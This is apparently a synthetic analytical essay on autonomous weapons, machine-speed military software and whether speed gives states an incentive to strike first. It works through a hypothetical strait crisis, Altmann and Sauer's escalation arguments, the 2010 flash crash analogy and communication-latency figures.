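# Machine-speed military AI and the incentive to strike first

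## Remote control, autonomy and striking first: the terms

Military software works at machine speed when it makes decisions and reacts faster than a person could decide or check. Navies have long relied on it for one narrow job, shooting down missiles that would reach the ship before the crew could respond. Armed forces are now building it into weapons that go out and look for targets. The war in Ukraine has pushed them along. The Straits Times, in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, put the drones' share of Russian casualties at about 70%, and reported that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. (The 70% covers drones in general, so it is evidence for drones rather than for autonomy.)

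Many officials and strategists expect a force whose weapons react at machine speed to beat one that waits for human operators. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that the pursuit of speed makes crises more dangerous. Later writers added that fear of a faster opponent can make a preemptive strike look attractive.

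Suppose two states, North and South, are in a crisis over a strait. Each has sent a few hundred armed drones to patrol it, and the two fleets fly within range of each other. North's drones send video to operators in a bunker, who order every attack over a radio link. South's drones carry software that can identify a hostile aircraft and shoot at it without a human order. Which side has reason to fire first?

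South may feel more pressure to strike first, because its drones would win an exchange of fire. But its drones would also respond fastest if North began, so South can wait. The pressure may instead be on North's commanders, who expect to lose any fight they don't start. We can't tell which without knowing how much a first salvo would destroy and what each side believes about the other, and the case doesn't include either.

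### Remote-controlled, automatic, autonomous

North has remote-controlled weapons, which are uncrewed and attack on orders that a human operator sends over a communications link. South has autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. This definition is close to the wording of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the White House ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days.

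*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. South's leaders have therefore decided in advance, and in general terms, the conditions under which their drones open fire, while North's leaders can still make that decision during a crisis.

Countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The UN expert group's draft definition, in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), is close to the American one. It covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand. Britain's 2017 definition, quoted by the Stockholm International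 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is much stricter. It requires a system that can understand "higher-level" intent and choose its own course of action, and South's drones might not qualify. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep working for two more years.

Automatic weapons are older and simpler. SIPRI uses the word only for systems that respond mechanically to sensor input, follow a fixed procedure, and cannot cope with uncertainty in their surroundings. The standard military example is the Phalanx, a close-in defensive weapon on US Navy ships. A crew can set it to engage incoming missiles without further approval because, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018), the ship could be lost in the seconds spent waiting. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) classes the Phalanx as automatic because it is fixed to a ship, fires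 at objects rather than people, and repeats preprogrammed actions within tight limits of time and setting. An autonomous weapon would roam an open and cluttered environment for a long time and attack targets of many kinds.

A small change to an automatic weapon can blur the line between automatic and autonomous. A gun that guards a base against mortar shells detects a shell in flight, computes its path, and shoots it down. Its computer can also trace the path back to where the shell was fired, and the gun could be set to fire there too. The procedure would be just as mechanical, but the target would be a mortar crew, at a spot nobody chose in advance, possibly next to a house. Altmann and Sauer use weapons that fire on the source of incoming fire to show that automatic and autonomous functions lie on a continuum, and they add that such weapons make it harder to tell defense from offense.

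The American definition avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on how complicated the surroundings are. It fits both a Phalanx that fires without approval and a South drone. The Department of Defense instead separates the two by use. It waives its special senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases, and target only materiel, when an attack comes too fast or in too great a mass. This seems the more useful approach for thinking about crises, because a gun that can only hit what is already flying at the ship is of very little use for starting a war.

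### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe the human role in these weapons by its place in a decision loop, a scheme Leys credits to Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can only stop an attack. With the human out of the loop, no person has any part in the attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

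The same machine can move between these arrangements. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the human in the loop. The drone can reportedly carry out the whole mission alone, but its makers and users choose not to let it. Other users may choose differently. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into) that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

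Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomy may amount to a checkbox in the control software, and that a remote-controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical from outside. North's commanders therefore do not know which setting South's drones over the strait are using. They will have to guess, and in a crisis people tend to plan for the worse possibility.

A human on the loop also provides less control than the term suggests. The supervisor can stop an attack only if there is time to do so, and Leys argues that the supervisor becomes at best irrelevant once the system operates faster than a person can react.

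### From detecting a target to attacking it

"Kill chain" is the military term for the whole sequence from finding a target to hitting it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose list SIPRI reproduces, divides the critical part into selecting a target and attacking it. Selecting covers searching for or detecting the target, identifying it and tracking it. Attacking covers intercepting the target and using force to neutralize, damage or destroy it. The Pentagon adds steps in between, such as pointing targets out to an operator, ranking them and timing the shot.

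In an engagement over the strait, a sensor on one of North's drones detects an object, and software tracks it. A person or software identifies it as a South drone rather than a civilian helicopter, ranks it against the forty other objects on the screen, and selects it as a target. A person or software then chooses when to fire and launches a missile, which homes in by itself for the last stretch. Under the Pentagon's rules, software may do nearly all of this and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator selected the target. North could automate every other step, and its remaining disadvantage would be the time one person takes to approve the target, plus the delay on the link.

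Even that one human step is hard to define. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular tank formation, and leave the rest to the weapon. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm, many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves, at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and it is doubtful that the operator's original choice still covers what the swarm attacks.

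Much military AI does not fire weapons. A decision-support system, for example, is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. Leys describes a concept from a study sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which battle-management software recommends courses of action to an air commander and helps direct both human pilots and robotic aircraft. The commander still makes the decisions, but sooner. CSIS would treat the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This view has some merit, because software that selects what a commander sees strongly influences the decision.

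Autonomous weapons and decision-support software are still worth keeping apart, because they can go wrong in different ways. A faulty autonomous weapon can open fire by itself, whereas an error in decision-support software leads to an attack only if a person acts on it. This protection depends on the person having time to think. Sauer warns of an operator who only pushes a button in response to whatever the machine has processed, and such an operator is in the loop in name only. Decision support can also narrow the speed gap between a side that keeps humans in control and one that doesn't. If North's software does the searching and ranking, North may be nearly as quick as South while a human still orders every attack.

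### Preemptive, preventive and surprise attacks

All three of these can mean firing the first shot. What separates preemption from prevention is the motive.

A preemptive strike is an attack that a state makes because it thinks the other side is about to attack. For example, South's drones change formation at dawn, and North's commanders take this for the start of an assault and fire first. A preventive strike is an attack that a state makes because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later. Suppose North learns that South will have five times as many drones in two years. North attacks the fleet now, although nobody in its government believes South is about to attack.

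One way to tell preemption from prevention is to ask what would have stopped the attack. Solid proof that South's dawn maneuver was an exercise would remove the whole reason for a preemptive attack. It would not reassure a government that fears the fleet its rival will have in two years. Hotlines and extra minutes for checking can therefore help against preemption, but much less against prevention.

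A surprise attack is one that the victim does not expect, whatever the attacker's motive. South might hit North's bunker without warning because it fears North now, because it fears what North may become, or because it sees a chance to take the strait. The last motive is opportunity rather than fear. Altmann and Sauer attribute stronger incentives for premeditated attacks, including surprise attacks, to lower costs, fewer casualties for the attacker, and swarms that are hard to defend against. Those are mostly reasons of opportunity. A leader who acts on them differs from one who fires because an enemy seems about to, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

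### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Analysts usually use Cold War concepts to judge whether a weapon gives leaders an incentive to strike first. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, published a study of missile defense. The study defined crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of each side's strategic forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons." Altmann and Sauer later applied the study's definitions to autonomous weapons.

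In this reasoning, a leader weighs the risks of striking first against the risk that the enemy will. The incentive to strike grows as the leader loses hope of avoiding war and as the advantage of striking first over striking second increases. Weapons planners can do little about the leader's hopes, but they can reduce that advantage by building forces that survive an attack. A state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, loses less by waiting, and its enemy gains less by attacking. If both sides have this capability, each leader also has less reason to fear that the other is tempted to strike. The agency's main example of a survivable force was the missile submarine, which an attacker cannot easily find. It judged that large numbers of accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each increase the incentive to strike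 first, because they threaten the enemy's means of retaliation.

The agency also called a weapon destabilizing if it gives leaders in a crisis a strong added reason to use nuclear weapons, especially in a hurry, before they can find out what is happening and think through their choices. The idea also applies to non-nuclear weapons, such as drones over a strait. Altmann and Sauer point to the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, whose preamble aimed at eliminating the capability for surprise attack. In this wider sense, crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. The agency stressed that crisis stability comes in degrees.

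Arms-race stability concerns how planned deployments affect the scope and pace of an arms race in the years before a crisis. If one side deploys a weapon, the other responds, and the first then deploys more, the original deployment was destabilizing in this sense. The agency did not consider every arms race bad. A race in defenses might wind down by itself once both sides felt safe, and a state sure of winning at an acceptable cost might even want a race. But the two kinds of instability can make each other worse. A side that feels vulnerable in a crisis buys weapons to fix the problem, and those weapons may leave both sides more vulnerable in the next crisis. South may have taken its operators out of the loop for this kind of reason.

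The declared policy of the United States ruled out a preemptive nuclear strike, but in the 1985 study the agency was concerned with whether Soviet leaders would believe this in a crisis. Similarly, if someone in the capital of North or South is convinced that the faster side wins, that belief can matter even if neither side has measured whose drones are faster, though it may not lead to an order to fire. A speed advantage, the gain from deciding and reacting faster whoever starts the fighting, differs from a first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking first rather than being attacked first. Does a belief in machine speed make striking first attractive, and if so, to the side that has the speed or the side that fears it?

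## Altmann and Sauer's argument, step by step

Altmann and Sauer's 2017 article in Survival gives two accounts of how autonomous weapons could lead to war. In one, fighting starts by accident because software on both sides has to react too fast for anyone to check it. In the other, leaders plan an attack because swarms of autonomous drones make an attack cheap and hard to defend against. Neither account describes a slow force striking first because it fears a fast one, an idea James Johnson stated in a single sentence in 2020.

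### How the operator becomes a liability

Altmann and Sauer begin with the benefits that supporters expect from autonomous weapons, including fewer personnel, lower costs, and no radio link for an enemy to jam or hijack. They consider saving time much more important than eliminating the link, because an autonomous drone doesn't have to wait for an operator's command and so has a clear tactical advantage over a remotely controlled, "slower" opponent.

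Altmann and Sauer attribute this claim to supporters, but they accept it. At the end of the article they call speed "undoubtedly" a tactical advantage, and they want a ban because they think that advantage is dangerous. They cite no battle, test or simulation in which a few saved seconds decided the outcome. They give only rough figures of up to a few seconds for the delay on the link and a few minutes for people to deliberate. On those figures, removing human deliberation would save more time than removing the link.

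Altmann and Sauer then argue that if autonomous drones beat remote-controlled ones, each state has a reason to take its operators out of the loop, even if it would rather keep them. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, conceding roughly this. People would keep general oversight and make any decisions that could wait without causing defeat. A state that falls behind can catch up fairly easily, because autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal, and civilian industry makes many of the parts. The price of lidar, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use, had recently dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and Altmann and Sauer think any country already developing such drones could produce some kind of autonomous weapon.

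This is a forecast, and the article includes a reason to doubt it. Autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which gives commanders a motive to keep a person in the decision chain. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that commanders want tight control over escalation and so should, in theory, resist handing too much to machines, but he suspects that fear of falling behind might overcome this reluctance. Russia has reportedly used a drone in Ukraine that can find and attack targets on its own. This fits the forecast, but one type of drone is weak evidence of how much armed forces in general will hand over to machines.

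### Fighting that starts by accident

Suppose North has followed South and taken its operators out of the loop. In a severe crisis, with both governments thinking war could break out, the two swarms are flying close together. The software on each side has a split second to respond to any sign of an attack by taking evasive action or shooting back. Then sunlight glints off a wing, and one side's software classifies the flash as a rocket flame. A sudden maneuver by the other swarm or a malfunction could have the same effect. One swarm fires and the other returns fire, without any leader having decided to do so.

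The reason to write software that fires on such poor evidence is that a swarm that doesn't shoot at once may never shoot at all. Altmann and Sauer are more explicit about this in *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, than in the 2017 article. They write that a coordinated attack by one swarm could wipe out the other within the flight time of a missile, which is a matter of seconds.

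So the accident depends on vulnerability as well as speed. If South's fleet could lose a tenth of its drones and still fight, its programmers could have the drones dodge and wait for a second sign of attack. Altmann and Sauer leave room for this, since the 2017 article lists evasion first and says the swarm would "possibly" counterattack. Their case is strongest if one salvo can destroy a whole swarm, which they assert but don't show. If they are right, speed then leads to the accident by removing the time in which a person might have noticed that the sun was the cause.

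Altmann and Sauer compare an encounter between swarms with the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War. Sunlight reflected off clouds set off one alarm, and a training tape fed into the warning system set off another. People double-checked and held back, which they had time to do because a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber takes hours. Two swarms within range of each other leave no comparable time for checking. The two sides also can't rehearse the encounter, because neither will share its software with the other.

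Leys thinks better engineering will not remove the problem. A more adaptable weapon would easily defeat a perfectly predictable one, so designers have a reason to leave some unpredictability in. What two armed forces learn from a clash between their current systems also may not apply to the next generation.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, know of no war that began by accident. They write that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. But people decided how to respond in those cases, and Altmann and Sauer's argument is about what happens when machines respond without them.

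### The flash crash comparison

Altmann and Sauer have no military example of two sides' software running out of control together, so they take two from commerce. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book before one of the sellers stepped in. The more serious example is the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010.

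That crash began with an order from a person. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official report on how a Kansas firm, Waddell & Reed Financial, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. There were too few ordinary buyers, and high-frequency traders' programs began buying the contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. These resales raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

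The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price then fell 12.75 points in roughly half a second, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, normally a quarter of a point, jumped to 6.5 points. CME's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers then returned, and prices began to recover. The program kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose.

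Altmann and Sauer are not quite right to say that "circuit breakers" established by monitoring authorities ended the crash. The trading pause was the exchange's own safeguard, as CME Group (2010) explained at the time. Regulators approved circuit breakers for individual stocks afterwards, in June, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Under the rule it describes, if a stock moves 10% within five minutes, every US exchange stops trading it for the next five.

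If anything, the correction supports their main point. The five-second pause worked because all trading in the contract went through one exchange, so nobody could keep selling during the pause. Altmann and Sauer argue that such a fail-safe needs an authority above the parties that can enforce shared rules, and there is none above states. A Foreign Policy article republished by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, makes the same observation about battlefields and warns of a "flash war".

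A state could build a circuit breaker into its own forces, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends that armed forces learn from the ones in the stock market. But if only South paused, its drones would hold their fire for five seconds while North's did not. South would accept this only if its fleet could survive those five seconds, so its decision again depends on how vulnerable the fleet is.

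A crisis is worse than a market in two other ways. An advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that its members doubted such a short pause would be enough if big news were driving prices down. On May 6 buyers needed only a moment to see that prices had fallen too far. In a crisis over a strait the bad news is real, and officers who get a moment to think may conclude that the attack is genuine. The sinking of a ship also can't be undone, whereas exchanges can reverse some of the damage from a crash by canceling clearly erroneous trades.

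In another way, the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs move nothing physical, so they can go on for as long as the exchange is open, whereas drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of ammunition. In an interview that Rodriguez summarizes, the military analyst Paul Scharre similarly distinguishes physical warfare, which logistics slow down, from cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. A runaway fight over the strait might end in minutes with most of both fleets lost, which would be a disaster for the two navies but not yet a war.

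Altmann and Sauer also mention that small crashes, and interventions to stop them, occurred daily in the markets of the time. That suggests runaway interactions are common among fast programs, and that they usually stay small when someone can halt them. Writers still use the comparison with markets, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a market crash affects only money. Market crashes are good evidence that programs can together produce a result nobody wanted, but we can't infer from them how often armed drones would do so or what governments would do next.

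### After the first shot

Leys uses a set of invented crises to examine what governments would do next. In one, the United States and China are already at odds in the South China Sea when an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defense system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and the logs that investigators might have used to explain it. Each government accuses the other, and fighting spreads.

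Ending the war is difficult too. The United States sends out stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese navy ship they meet. Then, early in the war, each side destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire. A submersible that cannot receive the news sinks a Chinese cruiser, American officials have to admit they can't call the others back, and China breaks off the talks.

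Leys offers two explanations for a first shot of this kind. The weapon may have a glitch, or its software may have arrived at a strategy that includes preemptive strikes, which the human commanders never foresaw. The second is an odd form of preemption, because the government responsible learns of the attack only afterwards, and no leader has to be afraid for it to happen.

In another of the invented crises, autonomy instead helps prevent escalation. A Russian air-defense battery near the border between Syria and Turkey shoots down a Turkish military jet with prominent politicians on board. Moscow says the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. Washington doesn't want to fight Russia, and the possible malfunction gives it a respectable reason not to. "If there is no one to blame, there is no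 one to bomb," Leys writes. Washington can instead press for inspections, or for Russia to pull its batteries back.

Whether the malfunction happened may not matter, as long as it is plausible. But Leys adds that leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible, and may retaliate to keep their threats credible.

The case between these two is a collision. A Chinese drone flies too close to a piloted American F-35 over disputed islands, and one of the jet's autonomous escorts rams the drone. No pilot dies, so neither public demands revenge, and both governments send more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely but less dangerous.

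Leys presents the scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions, and they can't show which outcome is more probable. They do show a step that Altmann and Sauer pass over quickly, which is that a fight between drones becomes a war only if leaders treat it as one. Leaders who want to avoid war will be looking for an excuse not to. A malfunction is a good excuse when one aircraft is lost, but it would be a poor one if South's swarm had just destroyed every drone North had. That is also the case in which the software has the least time to make sure.

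### Attacks that leaders plan

Altmann and Sauer's other account begins with a deliberate decision to attack. The three factors behind that decision are low casualties for the attacker, low cost and swarms. Low casualties make it politically easier to use force, especially in democracies. Swarms are hard to stop because they attack from many directions at once and keep going after losing some of their members.

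Altmann and Sauer's example is a Pentagon test from October 2016 with 103 tiny Perdix drones, which made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation in flight. A larger aircraft can carry such drones to the target area. Each drone could carry a few hundred grams at most, but that is enough to damage an antenna or kill a political leader. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of this is radically new by itself and that a cheap weapon isn't necessarily more likely to be used, but they think the combination creates a strong incentive to attack first.

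Decision speed is not one of the three factors, and this account depends little on it. If each of South's drones took ten seconds longer to choose a target, a planned raid on a radar station before dawn would be almost as effective, since the station doesn't move and nobody is shooting back yet. The drones would be just as cheap, and South would still risk no pilots. But the accident over the strait would be much less likely if those ten seconds gave somebody time to recognize the glint.

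Autonomy also helps a planned attack in other ways. A swarm that needs no radio link is harder to detect, and it doesn't need an operator for every drone. But these advantages come from doing without the link, and would remain even if the software were slow. The incentive to strike first also depends on how well defenses work, and Altmann and Sauer admit that nobody yet knows whether drones or countermeasures will prevail. The countermeasures they list include lasers, radio jammers, nets and trained hunting birds. If cheap defenses become effective against cheap drones, much of the reason to attack first disappears, however fast either side's software is.

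### A fast force facing a slow one

Near the end of their discussion of crises, Altmann and Sauer limit their argument. They write that against adversaries who lack autonomous weapons, "the escalatory mechanisms developed above would not take effect." They don't explain this claim, which matters a good deal for North and South.

It is mostly right about accidents. A runaway exchange needs software on both sides. If North still has human operators, they interrupt the sequence because they need time to react and can ask a superior before acting. But software on one side is enough to fire the first shot. South's drones could mistake the glint for a rocket and destroy a dozen of North's drones, and North's commanders would then have to decide how to respond. They would have more time to decide than a program would take, but they might have fewer drones left to use.

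Altmann and Sauer probably meant this sentence to cover only the accidents, because it looks wrong when applied to planned attacks. An attack on an opponent without autonomous weapons costs just as little and risks just as few of the attacker's soldiers, and such an opponent is probably worse at stopping a swarm.

On that reading, their article implies that runaway escalation is less likely between a fast force and a slow one than between two fast forces. But a state has a faster opponent to fear only when the two sides differ in speed. The accident Altmann and Sauer describe requires the sides to be alike, so their article doesn't show that slow states will strike fast ones first.

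North may, however, already have autonomous weapons and simply keep the autonomous function switched off. If its commanders become frightened enough, they can switch it on. There would then be two autonomous swarms over the strait, and the accident would become possible again. A frightened government may well find this more tempting than starting a war, because it is quick and can be reversed. Fear of a faster opponent could therefore cause Altmann and Sauer's accident without anyone ordering a preemptive strike.

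### Johnson's step from speed to preemption

Johnson, then a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, supplied the missing step in a passage about drone swarms and nuclear forces. He wrote that the speed of AI could "put the defender at a distinct disadvantage", which creates additional incentives to strike technologically superior rivals first. He made this point in one sentence, without an example or a source.

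The argument runs roughly as follows. North thinks South may attack. A machine-speed attack could be over before North's operators had done much about it, so waiting is worse than it used to be. If war is coming anyway, North, the slower state, would rather start it at a time it chooses, before South can use its greater speed.

This is a coherent reason to attack, but it depends on more than speed. Johnson uses "defender" to mean both the side that is attacked and the side that is slow, and these may be different sides. If North strikes first, South becomes the defender, and it has the fastest defenses in the region. Machine speed helps defenders too, as it does on ships. If half of South's fleet survives the opening salvo, North has started a war that it expected to lose. The salvo therefore has to destroy enough of South's drones, or the sensors they rely on, that South's speed no longer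 decides the battle.

North also has options other than attacking. It could spread its drones out or automate them. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the weaker side may come to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons, which might make a later crisis more dangerous.

Other writers had already connected speed with unstable crises. Leys described a growing first-mover advantage in 2018, but argued only that it created an incentive to develop the weapons early. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gave a talk on the subject, and GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* lists two features of autonomous weapons that could affect deterrence, faster operations and weaker human control. Horowitz has also pointed out that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that fear of a quick defeat could lead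 nuclear-armed states to automate their ability to strike first.

This is close to Johnson's step, but automating a strike is a preparation, which a government can make years before any crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) also discusses only preparations. He argues that countries might adopt riskier launch postures, such as giving local commanders advance authority to launch, if they feared losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Johnson has leaders ordering an attack in the middle of a crisis, which would take considerably stronger fear.

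Horowitz also gives the opposing case, that software could reduce the pressure for a hasty preemptive strike. By detecting a launch sooner, it could give leaders back some of the time that faster missiles take away. His example is nuclear warning, but better sensors over the strait could do the same for North. He thinks both sides have logical arguments, but that there is no empirical evidence yet to decide between them.

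Johnson responds to the lack of evidence by arguing that perceptions matter more than capabilities. He expects the effect of military AI on stability to depend largely on what states believe the technology can do. If so, North's leaders could strike first because they wrongly believe South has an advantage. This step is easier to defend because it doesn't require proof that machine speed wins battles, but it now needs evidence that leaders hold such beliefs and act on them.

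### The preemption argument in premises

Altmann and Sauer's point about delay and Johnson's point about the defender combine into one argument. Its first three premises concern weapons and battles, and its last two concern the people in charge. A threat to a state's nuclear forces would raise the stakes in the third premise. The argument leaves out accidents, which can happen whatever leaders believe, and planned attacks with cheap swarms, which a state can launch without fearing a faster opponent.

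1. Keeping a person in control of each attack costs time that an autonomous weapon saves.
2. Between otherwise similar forces, the saved time is often enough to decide who wins.
3. The slower side would do much better by attacking first than by waiting for the attack, because its opening blow would remove much of the faster side's advantage.
4. Leaders of the slower side believe all this.
5. When those leaders think an attack is coming, the belief moves them to strike, rather than to wait, disperse their forces or automate their own weapons.

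If all five hold, machine-speed weapons make preemptive strikes more likely, and the side that strikes is the one that fears the speed.

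## How much time human control costs

Approving an attack takes a person some time, so the first premise is trivially true. It matters only if the delay is long enough to lose a fight. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief argued in 2026 that a force that lets software decide is orders of magnitude faster than one that waits for a person. That is plausible for the decision alone. But an attack also includes sending the video, flying the weapon to the target and often reaching someone who can approve the strike, and the human share of the total time varies widely.

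### The delay on the link

American crews have long flown Predator and Reaper drones through geostationary satellites, about 36,000 kilometers up. A signal travels 72,000 kilometers up and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, the retired US Air Force colonel David Thirtyacre (2022) gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for drones that crews fly from beyond the horizon. The low end is almost all travel time, so ground networks, video processing and everything else add at most about three quarters of a second each way. According to U.S. Air Forces Central, because of the delay, crews near the runway launched and landed Predators over a direct radio link, and crews in the United States flew them in between.

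Satellites in low orbit remove most of this delay. Starlink's satellites fly at about 550 kilometers, and IEEE Communications Society's *GEO satellite internet from HughesNet and Viasat can’t compete with LEO Starlink* gives its median delay in early 2025 as 45 milliseconds, against 683 and 684 for two geostationary services. Those are round trips for civilian internet customers, and encrypted military video would probably take longer. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, has flown one over a low-orbit link. Its *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* reports significantly less delay but gives no figure. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fiber-optic cable, and light takes about a twentieth of a millisecond to travel through 10 kilometers of it.

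A short radio link should be just as quick, but CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* mentions delays of two to three seconds for Ukrainian pilots whose targets are a few kilometers away. Distance can't explain delays that long, so they must come from equipment and poor reception. It is also hard to believe that they are typical, because people can barely fly an aircraft by hand with that much delay.

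Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 dogfights in a virtual-reality simulator, with a delay of up to 1.25 seconds between moving the controls and seeing the aircraft respond. Each fight ended with a score for position, from 1 (directly behind the enemy and pointing at it) to -1 (directly in front of it). A delay of a quarter of a second made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and by 0.47 in those that began slowly. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, the pilots often hit the ground.

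Thirtyacre expects a drop of 0.41 to make defeat probable when the aircraft are evenly matched. The pilots in the experiment could hold an advantage even at the longest delay, but their simulated jet turned much harder than its opponent.

Thirtyacre puts the round trip over an older satellite link at 0.5 to 2 seconds, which is almost entirely within the harmful range. A low-orbit link could shorten it to less than a quarter of a second, a delay that made no difference. The delay does harm mainly when a person steers by hand, and Thirtyacre suggests letting onboard software manage the airspeed and predict how the aircraft will respond. If a drone flew itself and needed human approval only to shoot, the delay would occur once per shot instead of every time the drone turned.

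Software can beat a human pilot even when there is no satellite delay. In a simulated tournament that DARPA held in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems won all five gunfights against an experienced F-16 pilot sitting at the simulator. The program won by aiming and reacting better, but it also received exact data on its opponent's position, which real sensors would not provide. In 2023 the US Air Force flew a software-controlled F-16 against a crewed one, but it didn't announce who won.

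### One attack over the strait, timed

People usually take longer to interpret a picture than it takes to reach them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave participants 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They chose those limits to put people under pressure, so the figures are only a rough guide to how long a quick identification takes. Approval time is even harder to estimate, because an operator who already has authority to fire needs no further approval, while one who has to ask a superior may wait for the few minutes that Altmann and Sauer allow for deliberation.

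Suppose one of North's drones spots a South drone 3 kilometers away, and its missile flies at 300 meters a second. The older satellite link takes half a second each way. The operator needs 7 seconds to identify the target, and a superior needs one minute to approve the shot. In the same position, South's software needs one second to classify what it sees. The one-minute and one-second figures are assumptions.

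| Step | North, older satellite | North, low-orbit satellite | South, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | none |
| Identifying the target | 7 s | 7 s | 1 s |
| Approval by a superior | 60 s | 60 s | none |
| Order reaches the drone | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | none |
| Missile flight | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | 78 s | 77 s | 11 s |

Authorizing the operator in advance saves North 60 seconds, while a better satellite saves only one. If North does both, its attack takes 17 seconds against South's 11, and a person still chooses every target. Most of the gap in this example comes from the chain of command. North could shorten it without buying anything, but its leaders would then have less say over who starts the shooting. The missile's flight takes ten seconds whatever software either side uses.

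On land, the human decision can be an even smaller part of the total time. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), the former Slovak officer Jakub Jajcay describes six months on a Ukrainian team that flew small explosive drones by video link. In ideal conditions, an attack took about 15 minutes from request to impact. In CEPA's *From the Frontline I'd Rather Have a Mortar Than a Drone*, Jajcay adds that more than 30 minutes was not unusual. The team sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency, and a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground.

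A mortar crew has just as many people in charge but usually needs less than five minutes, so human control can't be what made the drones slow. A drone flying 10 kilometers at 100 kilometers an hour takes six minutes, and software that recognizes the target at the end saves a few seconds. Keeping a drone near the target would save nearly all of the 15 minutes, and a person can control that drone too. Jajcay mentions fiber-optic drones that land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass.

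### A slow link and a jammed link

Autonomy shortens a drone's reaction time and lets it finish its attack after the enemy has jammed the radio link. These advantages are easy to confuse, but a state could want autonomy purely because of jamming, without caring about reaction speed.

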